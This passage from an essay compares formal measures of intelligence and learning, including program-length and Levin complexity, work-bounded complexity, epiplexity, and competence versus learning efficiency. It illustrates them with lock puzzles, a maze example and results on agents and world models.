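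*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls a task fully reversible if mistakes can delay reaching the goal but never make it unreachable. Both of the new locks are fully reversible. The paper also assumes that each call to a helper independently produces progress with probability q. If the goal needs L steps of progress, the expected number of calls is at least L/q. On the forgiving lock, a random guess between the two binary keys is right half the time, so finding 100 keys takes 200 guesses on average. On the resetting lock, a partly correct code brings the agent no closer to the goal.

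The gap between the oracle and bare versions is better described as the information a program must start with because the environment won't supply it. This quantity is sensible, but it is nearly the opposite of what an agent learns from experience.

Using program-length IC as the reward creates a further problem. A computable agent is itself a program. If that program is 1,000 bits long and uses no randomness, any outcome the agent brings about has a bare IC of at most 1,000, because the agent's own program brings it about. Nothing the agent learns during its life can raise this limit. Copying a long list of random codes into the agent can raise it, but only the locks that happen to have those codes would give the agent any reward. A short program that learns well would therefore have a low limit on its reward, which seems wrong for a measure of general intelligence.

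Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length, fixes part of this. The bare complexity of the resetting lock rises to about 107 bits, the same as that of the jamming lock, because trying every code takes so long. With access to the dynamics, both complexities are about 10 bits. The gap between the two versions is then a little under 100 bits for these two locks and close to 0 for the forgiving one. The gap now separates the forgiving lock from the resetting one, but it no longer separates the resetting lock, whose code would take 10³² actions to find, from the jamming lock, whose code nobody can find.

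### Questions that carry more or less information

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows the same contrast between bits and experience in two theorems about learning from a teacher. The learner must identify one of N candidate rules by asking for the rule's answers to particular inputs. In general it may need up to N − 1 questions, because each answer may rule out only one candidate, just as a failed attempt rules out only one code. But suppose there are r independent yes-or-no features and one candidate for each subset of them, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the features in its subset are present. Then r well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right rule among the 2^r candidates. With r = 100, the learner needs 100 questions, while the general bound is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

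Badly chosen questions can be redundant. Suppose a rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1s. For 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), a rule that uses the last two digits outputs 0, 1 and 1, and so does a rule that uses only the first of the three. The output for 6 follows from the outputs for 3 and 5, so asking for it adds no information. Asking about 1 (001) instead would have distinguished the two rules.

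The paper's experiments show how large the effect can be. The task was to identify rules with 8, 12 or 16 unknown bits, and these bits were the same in the two cases compared here. When the learner could ask the right questions from a supplied list, it needed exactly as many answers as there were unknown bits in every trial. When questions arrived at random and 1% of them were drawn from the full range, a learner ruled out every alternative before reaching its limit in only 4.83% of 600 trials.

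Being able to return to an earlier state can also reduce the computation that learning requires. Rohatgi and Foster prove this for Block MDPs, environments in which a few hidden states produce many different observations. With resets, a learner can use a simpler kind of regression than it needs when every episode starts from the beginning.

### Bits that depend on the work allowed

*From Grind to Grasp* has a definition that covers both the jamming and the resetting lock. Work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest extra input with which a given system can reach a result using at most w units of work. For a procedure that receives the first part of an n-bit code and tries all ways of completing it, with one unit of work per attempt,

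K(w) = n − ⌊log₂ w⌋, for w between 1 and 2ⁿ

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the 100-bit code this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Bits the agent needs in advance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 1 million | 81 |
| 1 billion | 71 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0 |

The jamming lock allows one attempt, so it belongs in the first row. Bare program length allows unlimited attempts on the resetting lock, which puts it in the last row. A lock that jams after ten wrong codes would be near the top, at 97 bits. The gap varies with how much work the agent may do, so the evaluator has to specify that amount.

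The curve describes only this search procedure, and a better method may need less work. For example, on the forgiving lock an agent needs no bits in advance and only about 200 key presses.

The paper defines knowledge in the same way. A system knows how to reach a result if it can do so within stated limits on work and input. A program that tries every code doesn't know how to open the resetting lock within a million attempts, although it would eventually open it. This agrees with ordinary usage, since few people would say that a thief who could in principle try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations knows how to open the safe.

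### Structure and noise for a limited observer

AlphaZero, which learned to play games without records of human play, is a good test of whether program length captures learning. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules of its games and its learning algorithm are both short, so the trained network contains very little information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level, and they consider it clearly wrong to say that it learned next to nothing.

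McCane's gap has the same flaw. If a game has short rules and the opponent has a short program, K(μ) is small, so the gap is small no matter how long it takes to learn to play well.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing time. Take all probability models of some data X that run within T steps, and choose the model P that minimises

length of P + expected bits needed to encode X using P

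For the chosen model, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

If every lock has a fresh random code, the best model gives every code the same probability. This model takes only a few bits to state, so the epiplexity is close to a constant, while the entropy is about 100 bits. An agent that memorises one code has learned nothing it could use on the next lock. McCane's gap is 100 bits here, and it would also be 100 bits if the code followed a complicated pattern that applied to many other locks, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

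The time limit matters for codes that only look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from a random one. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. If a jamming lock's million-bit code comes from a 100-bit seed, its bare IC is about 100 bits plus the length of the generator, because a program can store the seed and compute the code. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a polynomial-time observer, the output of a good generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much entropy as a truly random string, here close to a million bits. An agent that can't work out the seed is in practically the same position as one facing a million coin flips.

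One can also estimate epiplexity in practice by training a neural network on a stream of data and recording how many bits it takes to encode each new item before training on it. Adding up the bits above the final level gives a rough estimate. If successive items take 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. A more rigorous method, which trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, usually gives lower estimates that correlate well with the rough ones.

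This is closer to "the content of learning" than McCane's gap is, at least for learners that resemble real ones. But as Finzi and colleagues emphasise, epiplexity measures structure in data whether or not that structure helps with any particular task. It also depends on T, so someone has to choose how much computation the learner gets.

### Competence and learning efficiency

McCane separately proposes two dimensions of intelligence. Agent competence is how well an agent performs relative to the oracle optimum, and learning efficiency is how quickly its competence improves with experience. The abstract gives no formulas, but a simple reconstruction measures competence as the agent's reward divided by the reward of an agent that knows the environment, and learning efficiency as the increase in this ratio over a fixed number of attempts.

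Imagine that Frank and Grace each go through the same maze 1,000 times. Frank follows a decent route that somebody taught him and rarely changes it. Grace starts with no idea and learns. Their competence might develop like this:

| Attempt | Frank | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

We can plot Frank and Grace as points whose coordinates are competence and the gain in competence since the first attempt. At attempt 10, Frank is at (0.62, 0.02) and Grace is at (0.30, 0.25), so he is more competent and she is the better learner. At attempt 100, he is at (0.65, 0.05) and she is at (0.80, 0.75), ahead on both. Υ would combine everything into one total, so two agents as different as these could have the same total. Keeping the dimensions separate seems like an improvement, though the number of attempts is another free parameter.

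Low learning efficiency can mean that an agent learns badly or that it had little left to learn. Someone who knew the maze from the start would score 1 for competence and 0 for learning efficiency. Learning efficiency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent knew at the start.

The oracle optimum is also a demanding standard, even for AIXI, which is optimal only on average over environments. An agent that knows which environment it is in can open all 2¹⁰⁰ jamming locks, while AIXI, like any other deterministic agent, opens only one. Its average competence across these locks is almost zero, and no other learner could do better. One could compare agents with AIXI instead, but that standard depends on the reference machine and isn't computable.

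For a single known environment, the optimum is computable under the conditions that *The Self-Improvement Problem* sets for computing an agent's score, such as a fixed number of steps. The computation works backwards from the end of every possible history, averaging over observations and picking the best action at each of the agent's turns.

Learning efficiency, as McCane describes it, counts experience but not computation. Grace might spend a year computing between two attempts and get the same score as somebody who learned as much from the same experience with hardly any computation. *From Grind to Grasp* instead defines acquisition depth, roughly the least work needed to produce a system with a required capability from instructions that are close to the shortest possible. It relates this to François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Acquisition depth is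 separate from the work the system needs once it has the capability. For example, finding out which worker can do which job may take many trials, while assigning the jobs afterwards takes almost no work.

An agent that is competent at many goals also needs more information than the gap for any one of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can achieve many different goals, each requiring several steps. If the range of goals is wide enough, the agent must have an accurate model of how its environment behaves. This means that an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. In a building with twenty jamming locks, the gap for opening any particular one is about 100 bits, but an agent that can open whichever lock somebody names must have all twenty codes, or about 2,000 bits.
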